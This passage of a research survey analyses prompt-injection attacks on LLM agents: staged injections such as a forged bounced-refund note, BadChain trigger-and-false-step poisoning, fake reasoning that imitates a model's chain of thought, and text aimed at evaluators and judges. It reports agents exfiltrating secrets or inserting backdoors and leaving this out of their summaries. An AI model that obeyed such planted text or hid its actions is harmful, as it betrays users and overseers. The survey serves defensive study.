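But the 67% depends on the experiment's setup. Rashidi placed the text at each position in the same number of runs, in tasks that often ended after one call. In a longer task, more agents would reach the second and third results, and more of the successes would come from those positions. This already happened in the file scenarios, where the agent has to find a file before it can read it. The attack succeeded in 2 of those 4 scenarios at the first tool and in 3 of 4 at the second.

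An attacker who knows that the agent filters its first tool result can put the instruction in the document that the agent opens next, or in several places at once. In 5 of the 20 scenarios, injected text in the second or third tool result succeeded in at least one run, so a perfect filter on the first result would have left all five open to attack. Rashidi acknowledges that an adaptive attacker defeats a filter on the first result, and advises filtering the second result as well where agents read files.

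Many attackers will not need to plan when the agent reads their text. A person who sends a malicious email controls only that email, and the user's task determines whether the agent reads it first or ninth.

Early text may still deserve more attention. Mou and colleagues built tasks that took about 15 steps on average and ran them on ReAct agents with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their attacker first watched the agent do the task without interference, then planted text only in places the agent had read. This should remove most runs in which the agent never reads the planted text, and planting it in the earliest place still worked best. They recommend stricter checks in the first few steps, which is sensible as long as the later steps keep their existing checks.

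Their results suggest that checks should not rely on spotting particular words. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 1% of the time with the standard wording from older benchmarks, but 59% of the time with wording that presented the attacker's action as the right tool to choose. Rashidi saw a similar spread on GPT-4o-mini, from 5 of 20 for a plain request to 15 of 20 for one that assigned the agent a new role. Rashidi reports no significant effect of wording, but compared each style only with the urgent one. Comparing the plain request directly with the new role gives a p-value of about 0.004. A filter that looks for words such as "important" or "override" would miss the style that worked best.

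### Attacks that act several steps later

A check on tool results can also miss attacks that look harmless when the text arrives. *AgentLAB*, a 2026 benchmark, divides a malicious goal into parts that the agent meets one at a time. It reports that attack success against GPT-4o rose from 0% to about 80% as the number of attack turns increased from zero to five. The attacker could also rewrite its text after each response, so the extra turns gave it more attempts as well as more steps over which to spread the goal.

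*ROPE* (2026) tested undefended agents on the benchmark's staged attacks, whose parts were spread over an inbox, a calendar and files. The attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% on Qwen3-235B and 28.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *ROPE*'s proposed defence, which traces the source of each value in a tool call, stopped all of the attacks. Spreading an attack over several results changes when the agent reads each part, but it doesn't change the source of a value such as the attacker's account number.

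Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, found staged attacks that worked on Claude Code and Codex. In one, an agent handles a shop's refunds. After it pays the first one, the response includes a note claiming that an earlier refund on another order bounced. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, and they match. Three steps after reading the note, it pays that customer again, sending $3,612.59, and lists the payment in an otherwise complete report.

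A filter that looks for commands would probably miss that note, which only states a false fact. A check on the agent's thoughts might miss it too, since repaying a customer whose refund had bounced would be reasonable. Liu and colleagues collected 479 attacks of this sort. They kept only attacks that had succeeded, so the number shows that many are possible but does not give a success rate.

One proposed defence checks each message or tool call just before it has a lasting or outside effect. A second model, the auditor, receives the user's task, the history so far and the pending action. It does not receive the agent's thoughts, because different agents record them inconsistently. The auditor splits the action into elements, such as the payee and the amount, and identifies what supplied each value and what led the agent to act. It blocks the action if a source that an attacker could have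 written had an unjustified effect on any element and also either pushed the agent towards the decision or conflicted with other evidence. Ordinary code checks that any passage the auditor cites exists.

With Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditor, this caught 86% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of harmless ones. The best competing method that Liu and colleagues ran with the same model caught 44% to 47% and wrongly blocked 16% to 33%. They used recorded runs, so they could not test what an agent would do after being blocked. The attackers also did not try to deceive the auditor.

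*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's pending action depends on an attacker's text. After each tool result, the program saves the agent's state and repeats the next step with a cleaned version of the result, without carrying out any actions. If the proposed action disappears, it probably depended on the attacker's text. The program also combines evidence from several neighbouring steps, in case the influence builds up slowly. No attack succeeded in the main tests on AgentDojo, and the false-alarm rate on harmless tasks was between 2% and 5%. The drawback is that the agent has to repeat part of its work after every tool result.

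Neither method removes the need for checks inside the tools. In the refund case, the order, the amount and the payee were all genuine, so a tool that verified only those would have paid the refund. To catch the error, the tool would also have had to query the payment processor to confirm whether the earlier refund had failed.

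## False reasoning in the prompt: poisoned examples and imitated thoughts

The staged attacks on refund and email agents planted false facts and left the reasoning to the model, but an attacker can also supply the reasoning. Early attacks that did this hid a false step in the worked examples developers gave to models. Newer ones imitate the thoughts a model writes for itself.

### Worked examples with a false step

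Early models needed worked examples for chain-of-thought reasoning, and some developers hired freelancers to write their prompts. In *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is either a dishonest freelancer or someone who intercepts the prompt on its way to the model.

A normal worked example consists of a question q, steps x₁ … xₘ and an answer a. The attacker rewrites some of the examples as

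[q + t, x₁, …, xₘ, x*, a*]

where t is a trigger, x* is a false step and a* is the answer that follows from it. The trigger is a few odd symbols or a rare phrase. In the maths tests, the false step multiplied the result by 2.1. If a user's question contains the trigger, the model works out the result, applies the false step and gives the wrong answer. GPT-4 answered questions without the trigger about as well as before, so a developer who tried out the prompt might notice nothing. The disguise was poorer on weaker models. On MATH, a set of hard maths problems, GPT-3.5's normal accuracy fell from 59.6% to 42.6% with one type of trigger.

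Averaged over six sets of maths, commonsense and letter puzzles, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. These rates count responses in which the model adopted the false step, even if it had already made a mistake of its own. Fewer answers matched the attacker's target exactly. On MATH, the attack succeeded 82.4% of the time on GPT-4, but 47.1% of answers matched the target.

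Most of the effect comes from the false step. When Xiang and colleagues left it out and changed only the final answers in the examples, the attack never succeeded more than 18.3% of the time. They also asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant. When the examples included the false step, GPT-4 described the phrase as a call for an extra operation, but without that step it treated the phrase as insignificant.

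Taking a vote across several reasoning chains does not help. When each model wrote ten chains and the most common answer was used, the attack did at least as well as with a single chain in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger. All ten chains start from the same poisoned examples, so they tend to contain the same error.

The attack has practical limits. The attacker has to both poison the examples and get the trigger into the user's question, and someone with that much access could do damage in simpler ways. The trigger's position can also matter. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, moving the trigger from the end of the question to the middle cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4 from 97% to 6%, though the move made almost no difference on commonsense questions.

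Xiang and colleagues tried two defences. One shuffled the steps in each example, and the other shuffled all the words in those steps. The table gives GPT-4's results on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. The accuracy figures are for clean prompts.

| Defence | Attack success, school maths | Accuracy, school maths | Attack success, true or false | Accuracy, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
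| None | 97.0% | 91.2% | 99.1% | 82.8% |
| Steps shuffled | 37.7% | 83.6% | 48.7% | 81.1% |
| Words shuffled | 0.4% | 53.5% | 0.7% | 79.0% |

They conclude that neither defence works well enough. That is true for maths, where shuffling the words stops the attack but also ruins the examples. On true-or-false questions, however, shuffling stopped nearly all attacks and lowered accuracy by only four points, which suggests that GPT-4 relied little on the reasoning in those examples.

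Later defences inspect the examples instead of scrambling them. *Critical-CoT* (2026) instructs a second model to look for any step that the problem does not require, that depends on particular wording in the question, or that changes the answer without justification. The model must then disregard the example and solve the problem from scratch. A model that can solve the problem this way hardly needs the example, so with current models the simplest defence may be to leave worked examples out. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of such attacks, describes two other defences. ICLShield adds clean examples to dilute the poisoned ones. UniGuardian removes parts of the prompt and treats a large change in the output as a sign of tampering.

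### Planted answers and poisoned plans

A preemptive-answer attack puts a plausible but wrong answer, rather than a method, in the prompt before the model starts to reason. The model may then adjust its reasoning to fit that answer or skip the reasoning altogether.

Planting answers now looks like a much weaker attack than BadChain. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 200 school maths problems. BadChain succeeded 89% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 82% on Qwen3-30B, while planted answers succeeded 15% and 18% of the time. One likely reason is that a planted answer conflicts with the model's own working, whereas poisoned examples teach the model a procedure that it then follows. *Rethinking Reasoning* describes two simple prompts that may reduce the remaining risk from planted answers. One makes the model restate the problem before solving it, and the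 other makes it review its reasoning afterwards.

Agents can also have worked examples in the form of sample plans. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) adapted BadChain to these plans in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*. Each poisoned example ends with an extra step that leads to the attacker's tool. The attacker puts the examples in the system instructions, the trigger in the user's request and the tool in the agent's toolkit. Across 13 models, agents used the attacker's tool in 42.1% of attempts on average, but the rate varied widely between models.

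| Model | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 50% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.3% | 8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.8% | 0% |

The low rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral are weak evidence of security, because those agents could hardly complete anything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, completed every ordinary task and used the attacker's tool in only 17.5% of attempts. Xiang and colleagues had concluded from four models that better reasoners are more vulnerable to poisoned examples, and this result counts against that as a general rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more vulnerable when Zhang and colleagues put the attacker's instruction directly in the user's message, an attack that succeeded 90.8% of the time.

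### Why imitated reasoning works

Reasoning models write their own chain of thought without examples to copy, so an attacker has to influence that reasoning another way, such as by writing text that imitates it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tested this on six OpenAI models, including GPT-5. A separate model read a harmful request and samples of the target's reasoning, then wrote fake reasoning that ended in a decision to comply. The researchers added this to the request and sent both as an ordinary user message.

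The experiment used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test of refusals. The requests succeeded 0% to 4% of the time when sent alone or with conventional jailbreaks. With fake reasoning, they succeeded about 60% of the time on average, with rates of 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 models and over 80% on the others. The rates for conventional jailbreaks came from OpenAI's own reports, so the comparison with them is rough.

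The attack also worked through a web page. An agent that could run commands had to summarise the page, which contained a request to upload a file of secrets. The request alone succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% on the other models. Adding fake reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model.

The style of the fake reasoning mattered much more than the quality of its argument. Fake reasoning that cited an absurd condition, such as the colour of the user's shirt, to justify compliance worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible reasons. When another model rewrote the fake reasoning to keep its argument but remove the target model's verbal habits, success fell from 61% to 10%.

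To find out why, the researchers built role probes. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and a probe is a simple classifier that reads those numbers. The researchers took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The passages were the same for every role, so the probe could learn only how the markers changed the hidden state. For any token t, the probe then gives a score that the paper calls CoTness:

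CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

where hₜ is the token's hidden state. A high score means that the model represents the token much as it represents text inside its own reasoning markers.

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b. The model's real reasoning scored 85% on average with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When they marked the whole conversation as the user's, the reasoning still scored 85%, and the probe gave it only a 2% probability of being user text. The probe was trained only on markers but responded to style, so reasoning-like wording must change the hidden state in much the same way as the reasoning marker does. Here, the wording outweighed the user marker. A likely cause is that the reasoning marker and style nearly always occur together in training, so training rarely requires the model to distinguish them.

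Fake reasoning scored 79% on average, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68%. The rewritten versions scored 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest-scoring group. Half of these attempts used the original style and half the rewritten one, so some of the rise reflects the difference between the two styles.

A second test avoids that problem. The researchers kept a malicious command fixed, varied the text around it and scored how strongly the model represented the command as the user's words. Over 1,000 attempts on an agent, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. The score still predicted success among attempts that all presented the command as coming from the user, which is good evidence that the hidden state captures something relevant to the attack. But the probes need access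 to a model's internals, so the researchers could use them only on open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. For GPT-5, they have only the success rates.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested whether such scores could be used to detect attacks. They adapted the role probe to measure how closely outside text resembled system instructions, and compared it with four other methods on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where guessing gives 0.5.

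| Method | Successful attacks, Qwen | Failed attacks, Qwen | Successful attacks, Gemma | Failed attacks, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe distinguished successful attacks from harmless prompts better than it distinguished failed attacks from them, as the theory predicts. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the trusted task, did even better. PIShield was best at detecting attacks that the model resisted. A developer who compares only overall scores could easily choose a detector that misses the attacks that do harm. Gupta and Tembey used one prompt format and modified several of the methods, so the ranking may differ in other settings.

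### Thought injection on newer models

Earlier studies of thought injection, including the foot-in-the-door experiments, often wrote the thought straight into the agent's context. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, November 2026) tested what an attacker can do with only a user message or a document. It also tested the effect of thinking tags, the markers some models put around their reasoning.

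Their first experiment had 6,000 trials. The researchers gave three models system instructions containing 150 customer records from a fictional bank and rules against sharing them. Each attack message contained a short false thought followed by a request for the data. The researchers ran 100 messages on each model, ten times with thinking tags around the false thought and ten times without. They counted a trial as a leak if any complete value from the records appeared in the model's reasoning or answer.

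| Model | Leaks without thinking tags | Leaks with thinking tags |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |

Removing the tags cut leaks by more than two thirds on GLM-5.3-Flash and made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The GLM result is odd, because that family has moved its reasoning to a separate channel and no longer relies on such tags. The model may have learned to associate them with reasoning anyway. Many of the messages were not strictly thoughts, and some imitated administrators' orders or notes from an earlier session, so the leak rates cover a mixture of tricks.

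The second experiment had 1,200 runs and a more realistic set-up. A ReAct-style agent had to summarise a business document in which the attacker had hidden text. The attacker wanted the agent either to connect to the attacker's server and expose secret files, or to insert a backdoor into a program and upload the result. The hidden text was either ordinary instructions, a reasoning trace from the target model, or a trace from the other model in the experiment. Each combination had 50 runs.

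| Target and attack | Own reasoning, tags | Own reasoning, no tags | Other model's reasoning, tags | Other model's reasoning, no tags | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, secret files | 42% | 8% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | 50% | 10% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, secret files | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, backdoor | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary instructions failed in all 400 runs, with or without tags. MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning worked best on that model, and removing the tags cut its success to about a fifth. Style and tags together therefore worked far better on MiniMax than style alone, which qualifies the role-confusion result that style alone was enough to make text look like reasoning.

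The successful attacks were also hard for users to notice. When MiniMax read its own reasoning with tags, its final summary omitted the planted text in about 70% of runs. GLM-5.2's summary omitted it in 90% to 100% of runs, even though most of those attacks failed. Both models nearly always warned the user about ordinary instructions.

The experiment does not fully separate style from content. To produce the reasoning text, Illendula and colleagues openly asked each model to do the malicious task and copied what it wrote, so the text also contained that model's plan for the task. A plan might help an attack whatever its style. The traces from the other model are a partial control because they also contain a plan, and they were much less effective on MiniMax. But the two plans may have differed in quality. Illendula and colleagues want to test the same plan written in different styles.

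The 0% for ordinary instructions may depend on their wording, which presented the task as a security exercise. A better-written instruction might have succeeded some of the time, since rewording alone made Mou and colleagues' attacks on GPT-5 far more successful. The two experiments used different models and goals, so their rates are not comparable.

### What the filters have to read

A program should still strip thinking tags from documents and tool results. This takes little effort, and on MiniMax it would have prevented most of the successful attacks. But attacks worded like MiniMax's own reasoning still succeeded in 9 of 100 runs without tags, and stripping had no measurable benefit on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

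Illendula and colleagues recommend, but did not build, a classifier that looks for reasoning-like text in untrusted material, perhaps tuned to the style of the model in use. It would need testing on legitimate documents in a similar style, such as meeting notes, technical diagnoses or published transcripts of AI models. Another option is to have a separate model rewrite outside text in a neutral style before the agent reads it. The fall from 61% to 10% in the role-confusion study suggests that this could help, although the researchers rewrote only the attacker's text and did not test rewriting as a defence. Rewriting could also change details that the agent needs, and the rewriting model would itself be exposed to the attack.

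Filters on the model's output have to cover its reasoning too. Of the 629 leaks in the first experiment, 20.8% appeared only in the reasoning, where a filter on the final answer would have missed them. Many services hide the reasoning from users, but a program may store it in logs or return it through an interface an attacker can read.

The paper warns that stripping tags may move leaks into the reasoning instead of preventing them. Counts calculated from its percentages support this warning on Qwen3.8-27B, where leaks found only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 when the tags were removed. On GLM-5.3-Flash, these leaks fell from about 19 to 11, and their share of all leaks rose only because other leaks fell by a larger proportion.

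A check on the final answer is even less useful against an agent that has already acted. In the document attacks, the harm was a network connection or a code upload, and the summary often looked normal. The program therefore has to examine the tool calls. An agent asked to summarise a document has no reason to connect to an unknown server, whatever its reasoning contains. Like the bookshop, the bank could use a tool that returns only the logged-in customer's records.

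### Fake reasoning in a public competition

Laboratory studies test the attacks that researchers think of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Participants planted text in a tool result, file or web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final response.

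Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far lower than the 60% in the role-confusion study, but they count every attempt, including failed drafts by people still improving an attack. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while most real attackers would know less.

The researchers used Gemini models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of 13,878 attempts, compared with 3.2% overall. Telling the agent to drop its critical or safety-related thinking succeeded 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time. The exact order of the strategies means little, because an attempt could carry several labels and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. The more informative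 result is that fake reasoning was among the three best strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models alike.

Ten of the 13 models ran with their thinking mode off, so they were not writing a separate chain of thought that the attacker's text could be mistaken for. Perhaps the models had learned in training to trust text in that style and still trusted it with thinking mode off. Fake reasoning may also simply be a good way to argue for the attacker's action. The competition's results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

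There is a little evidence on whether thinking helps models resist attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on Kimi K2, and the attacks worked 35% of the time with thinking off and 30% with it on. Across all models in the same reruns, fake reasoning succeeded 27% of the time, slightly less than three other strategies, at around 30%. The researchers suggest that each model may expect a different format for its reasoning, which would fit the November study, where GLM-5.2 mostly ignored MiniMax's format.

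### Monitoring the reasoning as it appears

All these attacks leave traces in the chain of thought, so a program can also look for them there. *Beyond Content Safety*, first published in March 2026, uses a second model as a monitor. It reads each step as the main model writes it, along with the original problem and all earlier steps. It gives a verdict, a type of error, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. If it finds an error, the program stops the main model before it reaches an answer.

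Wang and colleagues defined six types of error. To see which ones occur in practice, three annotators labelled the first faulty step in reasoning chains from ordinary tasks and from four attacks: BadChain, planted answers, OverThink and Deadlock. The last two waste computing power. OverThink adds misleading context to provoke long reasoning, and Deadlock uses crafted inputs to trap the model in a loop.

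| Error | What happens | Attack that mostly causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The model misreads the problem | OverThink (76.5% of its errors) |
| Logical fallacy | A step does not follow from the earlier ones | – |
| Calculation error | The method is right but the result is wrong | – |
| Reasoning loop | The model repeats itself without progress | Deadlock (56.2%) |
| Goal deviation | The reasoning drifts away from the question | BadChain (91.7%) |
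| Premature conclusion | The model answers without the steps to support it | Planted answers (67.0%) |

Ordinary mistakes were mostly fallacies, miscalculations and misreadings. A sudden rise in loops, drift or unsupported answers could therefore be a sign of an attack, although these also occur without one.

On 600 faulty chains, the monitor found the first bad step 92% of the time and named the right type of error 87.3% of the time. The best alternative, a model trained to grade steps in maths solutions, found 74.3% of the bad steps. PIGuard, a classifier that detects prompt injections, found 4.7%. It checks for the wording of an attack, which a corrupted step in a calculation usually doesn't contain. The monitor did worst on logical fallacies, at 77%.

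In live tests, the monitor cut BadChain's success from 89% to 0.5% on DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 82% to zero on Qwen3-30B. Planted answers never succeeded on either model. Stopping a chain protects the user from the false answer but does not produce the correct one, so the program still has to try again, preferably without the poisoned examples.

The monitor wrongly flagged 2.07% of correct chains in one test and 5.75% in another. These rates are low, but attacks may be rare, so most alerts could be false. If one chain in 1,000 is under attack and the monitor always catches it, a 2.07% false-alarm rate produces about 21 false alarms for each real attack. Automatically retrying flagged chains could handle these false alarms more easily than having a person read the alerts.

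The monitor also needs the model's raw reasoning. Wang and colleagues exclude services that return only a summary or a final answer, so a developer who rents a closed model may be unable to use the monitor. They assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the monitor, and they did not test attacks written to mislead it.

A bigger limitation for agents is that the tests of accuracy and hijacking used problems in maths, logic and general knowledge, where a bad step contradicts the question or an earlier step. An agent's reasoning can be valid and still lead to harm if it starts from a false fact. Given the forged observations in the bookshop, the model subtracted the dates correctly and approved the refund. A monitor that read the same forged date would probably have found nothing wrong with the reasoning.

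## Tree search and the corrupted evaluator

A monitor can miss a false fact if it reads the same planted text as the agent. The evaluator in a tree search often has the same problem, and its scores determine what the agent does next. An attacker who can influence those scores can therefore affect which proposed step the agent takes without changing the proposals.

### A web agent that tries several actions

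*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that searches through actions on websites. On each page, a language model called the policy suggests an action 20 times, and the program takes the five most common. It carries out each one and adds the resulting page to a list. It then picks a page from the list, scores it and repeats the process from there.

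The evaluator is GPT-4o, which reads the user's task, the earlier actions and screenshots of the pages so far. It gives 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if the agent is on the right track and 0 otherwise. The program averages 20 such judgements. Once a score is high enough or the program has explored 20 pages, the agent goes to the best page found. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the site and replays the actions that led there.

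Search raised the agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on copies of a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The gain depended heavily on the evaluator. On a sample of 200 tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 37% with GPT-4o's scores and 43.5% with perfect scores.

### A seller who edits one picture

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked a small version of this agent, which compared three actions and looked one step ahead. They wrote 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who can edit only their own listing. In some tasks, the attacker tries to mislead the agent about an item's price or colour. In others, the attacker tries to make it add the item to the cart or post a comment.

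In the tree-search tests, the attacker altered one picture, covering less than 5% of the page, too slightly for a person to notice. The changes misled a captioner, a small model that describes images in words for the agent. The captioner's parameters are public, so the researchers could calculate which changes would make it write the attacker's text.

Each run started on the page with the picture, and the researchers chose tasks that an earlier agent could complete when not under attack. The results therefore show what happens once a capable agent sees the picture, which happens less often than an attacker posting one.

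The captioner also let the researchers attack each component separately. They could give the false caption to the policy, the evaluator or both, and a clean caption to the rest. They then measured how much of the attack passed along each connection e between components:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

Here c is the text or action sent over the connection. AdvIn(c) is 1 if a later component that followed c perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. In the plain agent, λ was 0.92 between the captioner and the policy and 0.31 after the policy. Nearly every caption carried the attack, but GPT-4o acted on only about a third of them.

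The study also tested a reflection agent, which attempts the whole task before an evaluator reads the record of that attempt. If the evaluator judges that it failed, the evaluator writes advice and the agent tries once more. The plain agent's attack success rate was 31%, and the table shows the rates for the other two agents.

| Components given the false caption | Tree search | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
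| Policy only | 26% | 25% |
| Policy and evaluator | 38% | 36% |
| Evaluator only | 8% | 8% |

The evaluator blocked some attacks when given a clean caption, but when given a false one it made both agents less secure than the plain agent. When only the evaluator read the false caption, the policy sometimes proposed the attacker's action by chance, and the evaluator then favoured it. Wu and colleagues conclude that "the more the agent explores, the more it can be exploited".

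In the reflection agent, replacing a clean caption with a false one raised the share of runs in which the evaluator accepted a harmful first attempt from 18% to 21%, and the share in which it wrote harmful advice from 0% to 6%. Most of the rise from 25% to 36% therefore came from second attempts, after the evaluator had rejected the first.

With 200 tasks, the comparisons with the plain agent are uncertain. The rise from 31% to 38% is 14 tasks, and a simple test that treats the runs as independent gives p ≈ 0.14. The evidence that corrupting the evaluator matters is stronger, with p ≈ 0.01 for the difference between 26% and 38% and p ≈ 0.02 for the reflection agent's difference between 25% and 36%.

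The tests used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, now an old model, and the attack depended on a public captioner. When GPT-4o read the screenshot without captions, a different image attack on the plain agent succeeded only 10% of the time. No published work appears to repeat the evaluator experiment on models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest recent evidence is from Wang, who ran a tree-of-thoughts agent on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and found that attacks on the plan succeeded 64.8% of the time. The attacker could write directly to the plan and did not target the evaluator separately, so the result doesn't show whether a corrupted evaluator would still add to the risk.

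### What the evaluator can and cannot prevent

Suppose a search generates 15 candidate steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁵ ≈ 54%

An agent that picks a candidate at random still has only a 5% chance of doing harm. A perfect evaluator lowers this chance almost to zero, because it fails only if all 15 candidates are harmful. An evaluator that always scores harmful steps highest raises it to 54%. The agent's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the evaluator's scores.

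Keeping several branches does not protect a search against an inflated score. Suppose a harmful branch scores 10 and four safe ones score 8, 7, 6 and 5. A search that keeps the three highest-scoring branches keeps the harmful one and discards two safe ones. If each remaining branch produces five new steps, five of the 15 come from the harmful branch. If the evaluator also overrates those five, they can take all three places at the next level, leaving no safe branch.

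How the program combines scores along a branch can also affect the attack. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes two models that score each step of a mathematical solution. For one, the program scores the whole solution by its final step, and for the other, by its lowest-scoring step. An attacker who can inflate only the final step's score can hide an earlier bad step from the first method but not the second, because the earlier step's low score would still count.

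### One planted text can affect every branch

The 54% figure is calculated as if the candidate steps were independent, but they usually share the user's request, the earlier actions and the current page. If the page contains planted text, that text may influence every candidate.

As an extreme case, suppose the planted text has a 5% chance of working, and when it works it makes all 15 candidates harmful. Each candidate still has a 5% chance of being harmful, but the evaluator can prevent much less of the harm because it has no harmless candidate to choose when the text works.

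| Outcome | Independent steps | One text affects every step |
|---|---|---|
| At least one candidate is harmful | 54% | 5% |
| A perfect evaluator has no safe candidate | Almost 0% | 5% |
| An evaluator that favours harm picks a harmful step | 54% | 5% |

Harmful steps appear in fewer searches in the second case, but when they do appear, none of the candidates is safe. Real attacks probably fall between the two cases, with success rates that depend on the text. Wang attributes the high success rate of attacks against tree-of-thoughts to this lack of safe candidates, because the attacker's text seeded every branch. An evaluator should therefore be able to reject every candidate and stop the search, not just rank them.

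The same text can also reach the evaluator. The policy then proposes the attacker's action more often, and the evaluator gives it a higher score. Averaging 20 judgements does not solve this, because all 20 are based on the same page. Voting likewise did not help against poisoned worked examples.

### Using a different model as the evaluator

A developer can score the steps with a separate model instead of the policy itself. This helps if the second model is better at detecting attacks, but if it reads the same page, its scores can still rely on the same false price.

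Wang tested four defences that stopped the agent when they detected a problem. The weakest paired each agent with an auditor from another vendor, and attacks still succeeded 10.3% of the time. Wang suggests that models from different vendors share blind spots because their safety training is similar. The breakdown by model suggests a simpler explanation, that the auditor's quality probably mattered more than its vendor. All the successful attacks on these cross-vendor pairs occurred when Claude Opus 4.7 audited GPT-5.5, and 33.3% of attacks on that pair succeeded. When GPT-5.5 audited the two Claude models, no attacks succeeded. Claude Opus also let through 14.8% of attacks when it audited its own plans, while GPT-5.5 let through none.

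Attackers can also write text specifically for an evaluator. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes JudgeDeceiver, which computes text that makes a judge model prefer the answer containing it, wherever that answer appears in the list. Another attack gets a model to put emojis in its harmful responses. This lowered the detection of unsafe responses by an average of 12% across ten judges. In one test, detection by the judge ShieldLM fell from 71.9% to 3.5%.

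Evaluators can misjudge text even when it contains no instructions to them. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models trained to score answers. On average, they preferred a sound answer to a manipulated one in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the manipulation involved removing hedges, one model preferred the sound answer only 21.4% of the time. Larger models did not consistently do better.

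There is also evidence that careful formatting helps. In *ActGuard* (2026), a program used a separate model to check an agent's actions, marking outside text as data and keeping it separate from the decision rules. The attacker added an instruction addressed to the checker, but this caused no systematic loss of security across three different checker models. However, a direct instruction is easier to resist than a plausible false fact or text optimised against the checker.

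### Evaluators that never read the page

A stronger separation keeps untrusted text away from the evaluator. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model that reviews each action proposed by the browser's Gemini agent. This critic sees information about the action but no unfiltered web content. It judges whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. After a veto, the agent makes a new plan, or returns control to the user if it fails repeatedly.

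A planted instruction on the page cannot reach such a critic directly. But the attacker may still influence details of the action, such as a product name or a web address, so the program has to limit what those details can contain. *PlanGuard* (2026) has a related weakness. A planner working only from the user's request lists the tools the agent may use, and PlanGuard blocks all others. But when a listed tool is called with arguments that differ from the plan, a second model decides whether the difference is harmless by reading the agent's thoughts, which planted text may already have shaped.

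The critic would probably also miss false facts, such as a wrong price. The model that compared actions with the user's request missed them in the agent data injection tests. Parker reports no attack success rates, so it is unclear how much the critic helps in practice.

A critic model that sees only the action also cannot fully replace a tree search's evaluator, which has to read the resulting page to judge whether the agent is making progress. It is safer to use both. The critic first removes actions that do not fit the request, and the evaluator ranks the rest, so a high score cannot restore an action the critic has rejected.

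### Rules that apply before the score

Ordinary code can remove actions in the same way. If A is the set of proposed actions, the program first forms a smaller set

A′ = {a in A : the rules allow a}

and the search scores and expands only A′. A rule might forbid purchases, messages to new recipients or visits to unrelated sites. The attacker cannot override it by influencing a score, although they may still find a harmful action that the rule allows.

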